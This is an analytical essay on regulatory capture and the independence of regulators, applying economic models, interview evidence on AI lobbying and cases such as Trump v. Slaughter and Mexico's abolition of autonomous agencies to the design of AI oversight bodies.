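Bribery is the crudest way to influence an official and, in rich countries, probably one of the rarer ones. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) considered it less common than influence through the hope of a later job with the regulated firm or its lawyers. They quote a former US assistant secretary of defence's warning that officers who were too strict with contractors might damage their chances of a second career.

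A job offer also has an advantage over a bribe because everyone can see whom a firm hires. According to De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, this openness lets a firm show current regulators that it rewards leniency. A bribe has to stay secret, so an official who takes one cannot easily tell whether the firm keeps its promises.

The evidence on how officials respond to the prospect of an industry job is mixed. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed competence. However, commissioners who later went to work for industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office. These findings could both be true if a tough record gets officials noticed and they are tempted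 to be lenient only when a particular job is near.

If officials are banned from joining the companies they regulate, people with scarce skills may refuse to work for the regulator. De Chiara and Schwarz find that it is usually more efficient to make the right to move depend on what the official reported than to ban all moves. For example, a rule could bar officials from joining a company only if they had cleared one of its products.

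The problem is worse in AI because companies pay so much more than regulators. Suppose a regulator pays an engineer 100 a year and an AI company would pay 250. After three years at the regulator, the engineer has given up 450, and a later job at the company is the obvious way to earn some of it back. Higher public salaries would reduce the company's influence over the engineer even if they never matched its offer.

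Staff already move between governments and AI companies. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the United States, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Neither case proves that anyone traded a decision for a job, and the second may show only that Microsoft hires well-connected people.

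The French case also shows how the two kinds of capture can merge. Several interviewees said that lobbyists in Europe appeal to national pride to win better terms for local AI companies. A government that wants a national champion may press its regulator for the same leniency the company seeks. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects governments to compete with one another through AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law, while companies exploit the rivalry and sometimes try to capture the rules.

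### Information, money and a shared outlook

Firms that know more than their regulator can choose which facts to hand over, or give it more than it has time to read. According to von Knebel, Boeing lobbied for decades to certify its own aircraft, and this helped critical faults in the 737 MAX go undetected. An AI oversight body that relied on developers' own evaluations would be in a similar position. Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, although other developers were still publishing such details.

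The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. In Europe, 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission registered that year were with industry. Wei and colleagues, who collected these figures, also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less keen on it in private. Meeting counts measure access to officials, not influence on their decisions. Even where companies do influence a decision, some of their advice will be correct.

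Companies can influence officials indirectly by paying for research. Universities seldom own enough computing power to study large models, so academics turn to the companies that have it and tend to choose projects that suit those companies. One interviewee described asking a small group at a conference on fairness in computing, all of them very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever had a connection with Google's DeepMind. A large share had. A company can also benefit without changing anyone's mind, by giving researchers who already agree with it a professorship, an advisory role or a larger audience.

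Capture through a shared outlook, which scholars call cultural capture, is the hardest kind to regulate. Officials tend to believe people who resemble them, whom they know socially or whose status they admire. Seven of the interviews included concerns about status, such as elected officials wanting to be seen with a fashionable technology executive. An official influenced this way has broken no rule and may sincerely believe that the company is right.

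Firms may also reward a friendly regulator by not criticising it in public, as Laffont and Tirole observe. This would matter to a new AI oversight body, because its minister may see any hostile headline as a sign that the agency is failing.

### What it costs to keep an official honest

Stigler explained why industries want influence over regulators, and Laffont and Tirole modelled how a state can resist it. Their model has a monopoly firm, an agency that investigates it, and a legislature ("Congress") that decides how much to pay the firm. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress does not. If Congress has to set terms that a high-cost firm could survive on, a low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and keep the difference as profit.

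The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide proof but cannot invent it, so a low-cost firm has a reason to pay the agency to say that it found nothing.

Passing on a benefit is wasteful, however. A bribe carries legal risk, an expensive dinner is worth less to the official than it costs the company, and most officials dislike betraying their duty. In the model, it costs the firm 1 + λ dollars to give the official something worth one dollar, where λ (lambda) measures the waste. To keep the official honest, the state must add a reward for reporting the proof that satisfies this condition:

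reward ≥ firm's stake ÷ (1 + λ)

Suppose that hiding a fact is worth 100 to the firm and that half of anything it spends is lost on the way to the official. The official can then receive at most 50, so the reward for reporting the fact must be 50. It would have to be 80 if only a fifth were lost, and 20 if four-fifths were lost. Rules on gifts and later jobs can therefore save public money even if officials and companies find ways around them, because getting around the rules increases the share that is lost.

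The state can also reduce the firm's stake. If hiding the fact were worth only 60, a reward of 30 would be enough. In the model, Congress does this by giving a firm that appears to have high costs a weaker incentive to cut them, so a low-cost firm profits less from pretending. As a result, a firm whose costs really are high makes less effort to cut them, produces less and charges more. The threat of bribery therefore harms the public even though no bribe is paid.

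An AI developer might hide a test result showing that its model can help someone write malicious code. It has more reason to do so if it expects a permanent ban than if it expects a month's delay while it fixes the model. A milder first response could therefore lead to more honest reporting, although it would also do less to deter carelessness.

Rival pressure groups can reinforce each other rather than cancel out. Laffont and Tirole extend their model to include environmentalists who want a polluting firm to produce less. When Congress is poorly informed, it accepts lower output from a high-cost firm, so the environmentalists, like the firm, gain when the agency hides what it knows. Giving the environmentalists more power therefore raises the firm's profit. Consumers want high output, which requires good information, so they have no reason to pay the agency to stay silent. This result depends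 on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down.

A larger assumption is that Congress wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. If a government wants a fact hidden, it will not pay an official to reveal it. The formula therefore helps prevent capture by companies but not by ministers.

### Dividing knowledge between regulators

One response to capture is to ensure that no single regulator knows enough to be worth bribing. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting tasks and monitoring among several regulators can reduce the scope for corrupt deals, even if none of them is especially public-spirited. Aubert and Laffont explain that this works because a regulator who stays honest makes it harder for the firm to profit from a deal with another.

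In a simplified version of the earlier example, two regulators each hold evidence that would expose the fact, so the firm needs both to keep quiet. It can still spend at most 100, of which the regulators receive 50 in all, or 25 each. If the state rewards only the first regulator to come forward, and the two do not coordinate, a reward of 25 is enough, half the earlier amount. Competition authorities exploit similar distrust among cartel members when they waive the fine of the first to confess.

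The weakness is that the regulators may make a deal with each other. If they agree to stay silent, they can share 50, while reporting together would earn them only 25. The state then has to raise the reward to 50, as it would with a single regulator. The state can make such deals harder by giving the regulators different information, so that neither knows quite what the other could offer in a deal. Letting them supervise each other is dangerous, because each can then offer to overlook the other's faults.

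In *Separation of powers and development*, Laffont and Meleu (2001) found that the conditions that make separation of powers more valuable in poor countries also make it more expensive. A body meant to act as a check also needs political influence. When Ukraine restructured its coal industry in 1995, the government relied on the finance ministry to hold down spending, but the ministry was weak within the cabinet and reform was slow.

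A different argument favours fewer regulators. An agency that supervises only telecoms deals with the same few companies every week, hires from them and loses staff to them. Covering electricity, water and transport as well gives its staff other contacts and career options. No single industry then dominates the agency's work, and a favour to one industry may annoy the others. A single large company can also outmatch a small sectoral body, because its legal department may be bigger than the whole agency. Aubert and Laffont recommend that countries with few trained regulators begin with a centralised body and simple rules, and divide the work later.

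Overseeing many industries makes a regulator harder to capture, but this would protect an AI oversight body less than it protects a competition authority. A competition authority may investigate a truck cartel one year and a cement cartel the next. An AI oversight body would also deal with a variety of organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks, employers and schools. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the specialists who test those models would deal with the same few all the time. Putting these specialists inside a competition authority would protect its leadership from dependence on AI companies, although the specialists themselves would remain exposed.

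### How much capture the evidence supports

Stigler tested his theory on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railway journeys were long (trucks competed mainly on short ones) and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the effect he expected and together explained about half of the variation in limits among 48 states. For six-wheel trucks, they explained about a quarter.

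Some state limits on truck weight are hard to explain without the railways' influence. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler's statistical test is less conclusive, because one of its three factors, road quality, fits the public-interest theory just as well. A state that cared only about its roads would also allow heavier trucks where the roads were better.

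His second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, was weaker. More than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and Stigler himself called the results "not robust". An essay on ProMarket, a site about the political economy of markets, lists five weaknesses in his article, starting with the complaint that he "overclaims". In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein contributes a sceptical note, and Richard Epstein argues that interest groups still thrive but industry often comes second.

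Critics of the theory are right that capture is easy to allege and hard to prove. Von Knebel's examples include the US communications regulator, which repealed its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic in 2017 after years of industry lobbying. Its chairman had once been a lawyer for Verizon, an internet provider. But the repeal also followed a change of president, and a chairman who sincerely disliked the rules would have done the same.

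A regulator's later decisions can help show whether lax regulation resulted from capture or from error. British water companies made very large profits between 1990 and 1995, apparently because the regulator, Ofwat, was too lax. Ofwat then tightened its price limits, from an average of 5.2 percent for the industry in that period to 1.3 percent in the next five years and minus 2.1 percent for 2000 to 2005. The early laxity seems better explained by a new regulator's mistake than by capture, because a captured regulator would have had little reason to tighten the limits.

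The severity of capture also matters. Von Knebel borrows Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's distinction between strong capture, which makes regulation worse than having none, and weak capture, which leaves it doing some good, though less than it could. Abolishing the agency makes sense only under strong capture, and people who accuse an agency of capture often fail to say which kind they mean.

### What AI policy experts said in 2024

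For AI, the most systematic evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who conducted 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Two interviewees were current or former congressional staff, five came from universities and research organisations, and ten came from advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. Most were in the United States and four were in Europe. Nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models took part.

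Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted, then showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers drew up categories, the other two sorted the anonymous transcripts into them, and the first two settled disagreements.

| Channel | Interviews that identified it as important |
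|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

Setting the agenda means deciding what the argument is about. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or directed attention to text and image generation and away from police and military uses. They also proposed the measures others would use to judge them.

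On Stigler's account, large AI companies would want strict rules to keep rivals out. Most of the experts interviewed feared the opposite, that companies would get weak rules or none. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert thought the idea made no sense because the billion-dollar cost of a single training run is already a barrier.

Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that companies have captured American AI policy while the debate is still going on, and most of the experts they interviewed did not think this had happened. The experts also agreed little on what capture would have damaged, since they named 14 different goals for AI regulation. This is a reason to judge a regulator against the purpose set out in its statute instead of a public interest that people define differently.

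The counts are best read as a record of what informed outsiders worried about, not as a measure of how far any channel changed a rule. The table the researchers showed the experts may have prompted some of the answers, and people inside the companies might have answered differently. The interviews took place before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts said little about biased enforcement. That question has become more pressing since the EU's powers over model providers took effect in August 2026.

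### When companies help write the rules

Companies can shape a law before a legislature starts work on it. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on how it would scale up its models safely, and several developers made voluntary commitments at the White House. Some of the interviewed experts thought that such documents set the agenda for later regulation. One suspected that large companies want the law to copy what they already do, so that only their competitors have to change. Wei and colleagues reply that such agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation is often useful. A regulator with no rules of its own should not ignore company policies when they are the only working examples.

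The EU's expert group on AI ethics shows what can happen when industry has many of the seats. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists. Von Knebel reports that the group's guidelines won praise worldwide, but that it had removed "red lines" against autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives considered a positive vision. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The guidelines were not binding, so the group had less power than people drafting a statute, but it influenced which questions the public thought were still open.

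People at AI companies also propose designs for the oversight system itself. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments make firms buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is an academic, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Their argument is partly against industry power, since they object that governments rely too much on industry for technical standards and so leave private bodies to make choices about values that elected bodies should make. Under their plan, governments would set the required outcomes, such as a low accident rate, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them.

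The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that governments would license and audit these regulators, and would write rules to keep them competing honestly. They don't expect the approach to work in all circumstances. Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. The US government gave a few of them official status and, in von Knebel's account, the resulting oligopoly contributed to the financial crisis of 2008. Governments would also need technical staff to audit the private regulators, because a government that cannot test an AI model itself will find it hard to tell whether a regulator has tested it properly.

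## What makes a regulator independent, and what happens when the protection is removed

Rules on gifts and later jobs limit what a company can offer an official, but they do little about a minister who wants a case dropped. Legislatures therefore write protections into an agency's founding law that cover how its leaders are appointed and removed and who can change their decisions. These protections make up the agency's formal independence. Its de facto independence, meaning its actual freedom from outside pressure, can be greater or smaller.

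One explanation for why politicians give up control over regulators is that it makes their promises more credible. Gilardi (2002) tested this on regulators in Western Europe in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*. Investors know that elected governments change their policies and eventually lose office. A private company will hesitate to build a phone network if the minister who sets the rules also owns the state phone company. A promise of fair treatment is easier to believe if the rules come from an agency that the minister can't easily steer.

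### Seven protections and the pressure each one blocks

A minister who chooses an agency's head alone can pick someone loyal and may never need to apply pressure. Requiring a second body's approval makes this harder. At the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, the President nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The requirement has less effect when one party controls both the presidency and the Senate.

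An official whose term runs past the next election has less reason to worry about who wins it. An official who hopes for a second term, however, has to please whoever grants it. In Portugal, the government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, who chaired the competition authority, after he quarrelled with ministers over tough measures against former state-owned utilities. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found far more cases of this kind than outright dismissals. A single long term removes the problem, but the official then needs a new job, and a regulated company may offer one.

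A for-cause removal rule protects an official who has just made an unpopular decision, because the government has to give a reason for the dismissal, such as misconduct, and the official can challenge it in court. Without that rule, the threat of dismissal is often enough to make an official leave. Hanretty and Koop observe that most agency heads resign before anyone dismisses them.

A ban on instructions protects individual cases. Without one, a minister can order the agency's head to close a case, even if the head is guaranteed a full term in office. Such a ban is hard to enforce because a phone call may leave no record. German competition law instead allows the economy minister to give the competition authority general instructions but requires the minister to publish them.

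The fifth choice is between one head and a board. A single head decides faster, and the public knows whom to blame, but a government has only one person to win over or replace. With a board of five, it must win over or replace three. Britain has just replaced a single head with a board. Until September 2026, the law gave all the powers of its data protection authority to one person, the Information Commissioner. On 30 September an Information Commission took over, and its executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It started with an interim chief executive, seven new non-executive members and no permanent chair. Its powers are the same as before. A board spreads the risk of pressure only if the government doesn't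 choose all its members for their loyalty.

An agency that controls its own staff is protected from a slower kind of pressure. When inspectors belong to a ministry instead, the ministry decides their promotions and can recall them. Brazil's data protection agency, for example, began inside the presidency and later received a more autonomous legal form. An agency that sets its own pay scales can also compete better for engineers, which matters a great deal for AI oversight.

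Finally, the law has to settle who may overturn the agency's decisions. A company that can appeal only to a court has to argue about law and evidence, whereas one that can appeal to a minister may do better to argue about jobs. Germany again allows political intervention but makes it public. The economy minister may approve a merger that the competition authority has blocked if the public benefits outweigh the harm. In 2016 the minister did this for the supermarket chains Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann, and a court suspended the approval a few months later.

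A government that cannot use one of these routes can try another, including the agency's budget, so a law with only one or two of the protections may achieve little.

### Scoring formal independence

Gilardi measured such protections by asking 21 questions about each agency's statute and scoring each answer from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). The questions fall into five groups: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board members, its relations with government and parliament, its control of money and organisation, and the extent of its powers. The agency's index is the average of its five group averages. No question directly covers whether a minister may give the agency instructions.

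The FTC is a good example because in June 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the rule that a President could remove its commissioners only for cause. The table applies Gilardi's six questions about board members to the FTC before and after the ruling.

| Question about the commissioners | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term (seven years) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Who appoints them (President and Senate) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
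| Dismissal (for cause, then at will) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Other government posts (not allowed) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reappointment (no limit) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Independence as a formal condition of appointment (none) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The average for board members falls by 0.11. Since they make up one of five groups, the whole index falls by only 0.02, or about 0.045 if the chair's score drops by the same amount. A stricter scorer might lower the score for the seven-year term to 0.20, because the term now also depends on the President's discretion. Even then the index would fall by less than 0.09.

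That is a very small change for the biggest loss of legal protection in the commission's history. The index adds up the protections as if they were separate, but some depend on others. A seven-year term protects a commissioner much less if the President can dismiss them at any time. Gilardi acknowledged this problem, calling any way of combining the variables "unavoidably arbitrary" and choosing equal weights as the simplest.

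Hanretty and Koop derived the weights from the data, using a statistical model that estimates how well each provision separates strongly protected agencies from weakly protected ones. Rules on whether the head may hold other public posts got a weight of 1.52, protection from dismissal 0.58 and the source of funding only 0.13. They dropped the method of appointment because it did not fit the pattern at all. The weights reflect which provisions tend to appear together in statutes, not which ones would stop a determined minister.

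### How well the law predicts practice

Gilardi's first set of 33 regulators scored between 0 for independence, where a ministry did the job itself, and 0.75, for the energy regulators of Belgium and Italy. Market regulators scored higher than food safety and medicines regulators. In later data from *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010), most competition authorities scored in the middle. Governments seem to have granted the most independence where they wanted to attract investors. An AI oversight body that deals mainly with safety has more in common with a food or medicines agency, so its founders may have to argue harder for protection.

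Gilardi and Maggetti's chapter measures independence in practice using indicators such as how often staff move between the agency and politics, and how much politicians influence its budget and organisation. For 16 European regulators, formal independence scores explained about 5 percent of the variation in actual independence from politicians, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less independent in practice.

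Sixteen agencies are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Hanretty and Koop studied 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries, using the careers of 321 agency heads. They combined the rate at which heads turn over with the share of changes of government that brought a new head within six months. At the Greek financial markets regulator, a new head followed that quickly after one of five changes of government, when the government that took office in 2004 replaced the entire board.

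Tenure is a flawed measure of independence because an obedient head can also last a long time. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served at least twelve years and found little sign that they were obedient. One of them, the first head of Sweden's environmental agency, had successfully opposed the government's plan to dam a river.

In the raw data, formal and actual independence were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). After accounting for other differences between countries, stronger statutes were associated with more independence, but the effect was modest. A typical difference in the rule of law, roughly the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had about twice the effect of a typical difference in the statute. Regulators were also more independent where the government needed the consent of more parties or institutions. To match the German regulator's independence,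 the Greek regulator would have needed both Norway's level of rule of law and one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

This is discouraging for countries with weak courts, but a legislature should still start with statutes. It can rewrite an agency's law in a year, while strengthening the rule of law takes longer.

### "Complete independence" in EU law

The EU has gone further than most places in making independence a legal duty. Its 1995 data protection directive required national authorities to act with "complete independence", and the GDPR, which replaced it, uses the same words. The Court of Justice interpreted the phrase broadly in three cases brought by the European Commission.

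The first, in 2010, concerned Germany, where state governments supervised the authorities that checked private companies' use of data. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of those companies, and that democracy required an elected government to supervise them. The Court disagreed, holding that the mere risk of political influence was enough to break the rule, because an authority might guess what the government wanted and comply in advance.

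Austria's authority was free from instructions, but in 2012 the Court found that this was not enough. The official who ran its daily business was a federal civil servant supervised by a superior, its staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work.

Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority in January 2012, more than two and a half years before the commissioner's six-year term was due to end. The government defended this as a reorganisation. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a country may reorganise its regulator but must respect the sitting commissioner's term. Otherwise any government could get around a ban on dismissal by closing the agency and opening another.

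The AI Act protects regulators' independence less than the GDPR does. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it sets no minimum term and does not restrict dismissal. Under the GDPR, members of data protection authorities serve at least four years and can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Hungary and Ireland have each given a government minister the leading role under the AI Act, which they could not do for data protection.

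AI in policing, border control and the courts is the exception, because its supervisors must meet the same standard of independence as data protection authorities. In these areas the state is the customer and has the most to hide. But the state also uses software to decide on welfare payments, and an authority answerable to a minister can supervise that software.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners, no more than three of whom could belong to the same party. The President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

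When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump named a new chair, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later. In March Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not allege misconduct but said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling and took the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled for Trump, six to three.

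Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single President, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. No President can do this alone, so other officials exercise part of that power, and he argued that a President who can't remove them can't be responsible for what they do. Roberts found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster.

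The majority then reasoned that FTC commissioners exercise executive power. The commissioners write binding rules, decide cases inside the agency and sue companies in court, where in 2025 they won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had upheld the same removal clause by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts argued that these labels never made sense and that later cases had already abandoned them, and the majority overruled the decision.

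Slaughter pointed out that Congress had relied on the 1935 ruling for decades when it set up agencies. The majority replied that an agency insulated from the President is still exposed to politics, because it becomes more dependent on Congress. Roberts supported this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress has been creating independent agencies since 1887. In her view, the historical record is mixed, so the Court should not have treated it as settling the matter. She also wrote that the ruling gives the President "a power unknown even to the English Crown" (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

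The majority left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because the first two national banks influenced monetary policy and were not under the President's full control. The dissenters asked why only monetary policy should be exempt from a constitutional rule, and how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble those early banks to keep the exemption.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, keep her post while her lawsuit continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes this as upholding the governors' protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling. The Court refused to suspend a lower court's order because it found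 the government unlikely to win, and it did not decide whether Trump may eventually remove Cook.

The removal clause protected the minority commissioners' right to stay at the FTC, read the files and object in public. It had never given the Democrats control of the agency. After Khan resigned, the commission was split two to two, and Trump could nominate someone to the empty seat and gain a majority. Since the firings, all the remaining commissioners have been Republicans. The statute still limits how many commissioners can belong to one party, but a President can comply by leaving the other seats vacant.

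Dozens of other agencies have similar clauses, which now look unlikely to survive. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that policy will swing more from one President to the next. The Court's reasoning might also apply to ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the rules protecting them.

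### Whether Congress could create an independent AI commission

Ten weeks after the ruling, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposed in *The AI Regulatory Commission* a federal AI regulator that could investigate companies, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. He prefers five members to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. He thinks the commission should in principle also be independent, to reduce political pressure, but he thinks it unlikely that Congress can still make it so.

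An effective AI regulator needs the powers that led the Court to classify the FTC as an executive agency, and it could not use the Federal Reserve exception because AI regulation has no eighteenth-century precedent. As a fallback, Sunstein proposes that the President publicly promise to remove members only for cause. No court would enforce the promise, though breaking it might embarrass the President.

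The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use voting rules instead. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes for any decision. A President with three loyal members could not relax a safety rule without a vote from the other party. But the commission could not fine a developer without that vote either, and a President could block every decision by leaving two seats empty. These rules would suit an agency whose main danger is acting too much, but an AI regulator that can't act leaves developers free to do as they like.

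The opinion may leave room for a better option. The Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, and it distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore probably create a protected body that tests AI models and reports its findings, while an agency under the President issues the orders and fines. Getting access to the models would be the hard part, because a body that forces companies to hand them over starts to look executive.

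The ruling binds only the federal government. It does not prevent a state such as New York from protecting the head of its own AI office, if the state's constitution allows it.

### Mexico abolishes its autonomous agencies

Mexico abolished seven autonomous bodies through a constitutional amendment published in December 2024, under President Claudia Sheinbaum. They included the competition commission (COFECE), the telecoms regulator and the institute responsible for data protection and access to government information. Sheinbaum's predecessor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, had proposed abolishing several autonomous bodies early that year, arguing that they lacked democratic legitimacy, were politically biased and cost too much.

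The three fields went to different bodies. Data protection went to the government's anti-corruption ministry, which now polices other ministries' use of personal data although it belongs to the same cabinet. Telecoms regulation went to a new commission attached to the government's digital agency. Competition, including in telecoms, went to a new National Antimonopoly Commission. Baker McKenzie's *Mexico* describes it as a decentralised agency under the Ministry of Economy with technical and operational independence. The President names its five commissioners and the Senate ratifies them.

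Trade law probably explains why competition regulation kept the most autonomy. The Wilson Center's *Reevaluating Autonomy* reports a Mexican think tank's warning that abolishing the competition and telecoms regulators could breach the trade agreement with the United States and Canada, which requires independent bodies in both fields. Opportimes' *The National Antitrust Commission begins operations in Mexico* (2025) says one purpose of the new commission is to comply with that agreement.

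The change immediately disrupted COFECE's investigations, because the law of July 2025 suspended all their deadlines until the new commission took office on 17 October. Otherwise there was a good deal of continuity, as COFECE's last head, Andrea Marván Saltiel, became the new commission's president and other experienced officials stayed on.

The new commission has stronger formal powers than the old one. It can fine a company in a cartel up to 15 percent of the company's annual income in Mexico, and more mergers need its approval. But it has fewer staff, has taken on the old telecoms regulator's competition cases, and must decide on mergers in 30 working days instead of 60. Loubet Mezquita and Fuentes Andersson, who practise law in Mexico City, call the evidence from its first ten months "mixed but not discouraging" in *Mexico's new competition authority after the 2025 reforms* (2026).

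The commission has been active. In March 2026 it fined Praxair and two companies of the Infra group about 800 million pesos for exclusivity clauses in contracts to supply private clinics with medical oxygen (La Silla Rota, *CNA sanciona a empresas por exclusividad en venta de oxígeno medicinal*, 2026). It later fined nine companies and managers 67 million pesos for coordinating their bids for federal contracts (Periódico Zócalo, *CNA multa con 67 mdp a empresas por prácticas monopólicas*, 2026). From July to September it cleared 40 mergers worth 541 billion pesos (Quadratín Edomex, *Multó Comisión Antimonopolio omisiones de julio a septiembre por 10 mdp*, 2026).

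These cases are weak evidence about the loss of independence, because the oxygen suppliers were private companies and the government was the victim in the bidding case. A better test would be a case against Pemex, the state oil company, or a merger that the President wants. The commission's public language has moved closer to the government's. A February 2026 report by the Comisión Antimonopolio (2026) justifies competition in terms of "Mexican Humanism", the governing party's name for its philosophy, and the commission's *Primer Informe Trimestral 2026* (2026) has a section on alignment with national planning. A dependent agency can keep fining cartels for years if the government also dislikes them. Its dependence shows only when the two disagree, and by then officials may have learned which cases to avoid.

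### The case against independence

López Obrador and Roberts, despite their very different political traditions, made much the same objection, that independent regulators write rules and impose penalties but voters can't remove them. Roberts argued that when the President controls every agency, the people know whom to blame and whom to fire. The Wilson Center essay criticizing Mexico's reform concedes that nobody had systematically evaluated whether most of the abolished bodies did any good. This made them hard to defend.

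The objection has force for AI, where a regulator may have to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for cheaper services or better medicines. Expertise can help estimate that risk, but it can't settle how much of it people should accept. The legislature could sensibly answer that question in the statute and leave the agency to apply the answer to particular companies. Independence is easiest to justify for the agency's task, because few people want a minister deciding which firm to punish.

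The usual reply to the objection that independent regulators are unaccountable is that officials can answer for their decisions without taking orders. In a 2010 case against Germany, the EU Court of Justice said that a parliament can appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers by law and require it to report on its work without letting ministers interfere in cases. Mexico's commission reports every quarter, and the Chamber of Deputies publishes the reports.

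Hearings also let members of parliament question an agency's head and embarrass her, but they can't order her to drop a case. The head of Spain's competition authority, which also supervises energy, appears before a parliamentary committee every year. After the blackout of April 2025, the committee heard her within about two weeks instead of waiting for the annual session. At the 2026 hearing, she started with the blackout and then reviewed her whole mandate (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

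Courts are a stronger check, but they tend to restrain an overzealous regulator better than a timid one. A fined company has the money and the motive to sue. People who would have benefited from a stricter decision often don't know that the agency made a decision, and may have no right to challenge it. Giving complainants the right to a reasoned decision, and to appeal against it, would make the check more balanced.

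## Who pays for the regulator, and what the payer gains

A minister who can't dismiss an agency's head can still weaken the agency by underfunding it. When investigators leave, the agency can't afford to replace them, and cases lapse without anyone ordering it to drop them.

Agencies get their money from the state budget, levies on the firms they regulate, fees for filings such as merger notifications, fines, and donors. Most combine several of these. A payer gains influence over an agency if it can change the amount when it dislikes the agency's decisions. Taxpayers therefore have almost no influence over the many regulators they fund, while the finance minister has a lot.

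### The state budget

An annual budget gives this leverage to the people who draft it and vote on it, usually the finance ministry and the governing party. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face* draws on a 2021 roundtable and interviews with regulators from Africa and Latin America. It found that lack of money and threats to independence were the two main obstacles, and that each makes the other worse when a ministry or the executive controls the budget. Enforcement against public bodies suffers in particular.

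In 2000, Argentina's Congress passed a data protection law that required the Senate to approve the head of the new authority. The president vetoed that protection on budgetary grounds and the following year put the office inside the justice ministry, where the minister could dismiss its director like any other employee. Eduardo Bertoni, who ran the authority from 2016 to 2020, recounts this in a foreword to the same study. Argentina did not move the authority to an independent body with its own budget until 2017.

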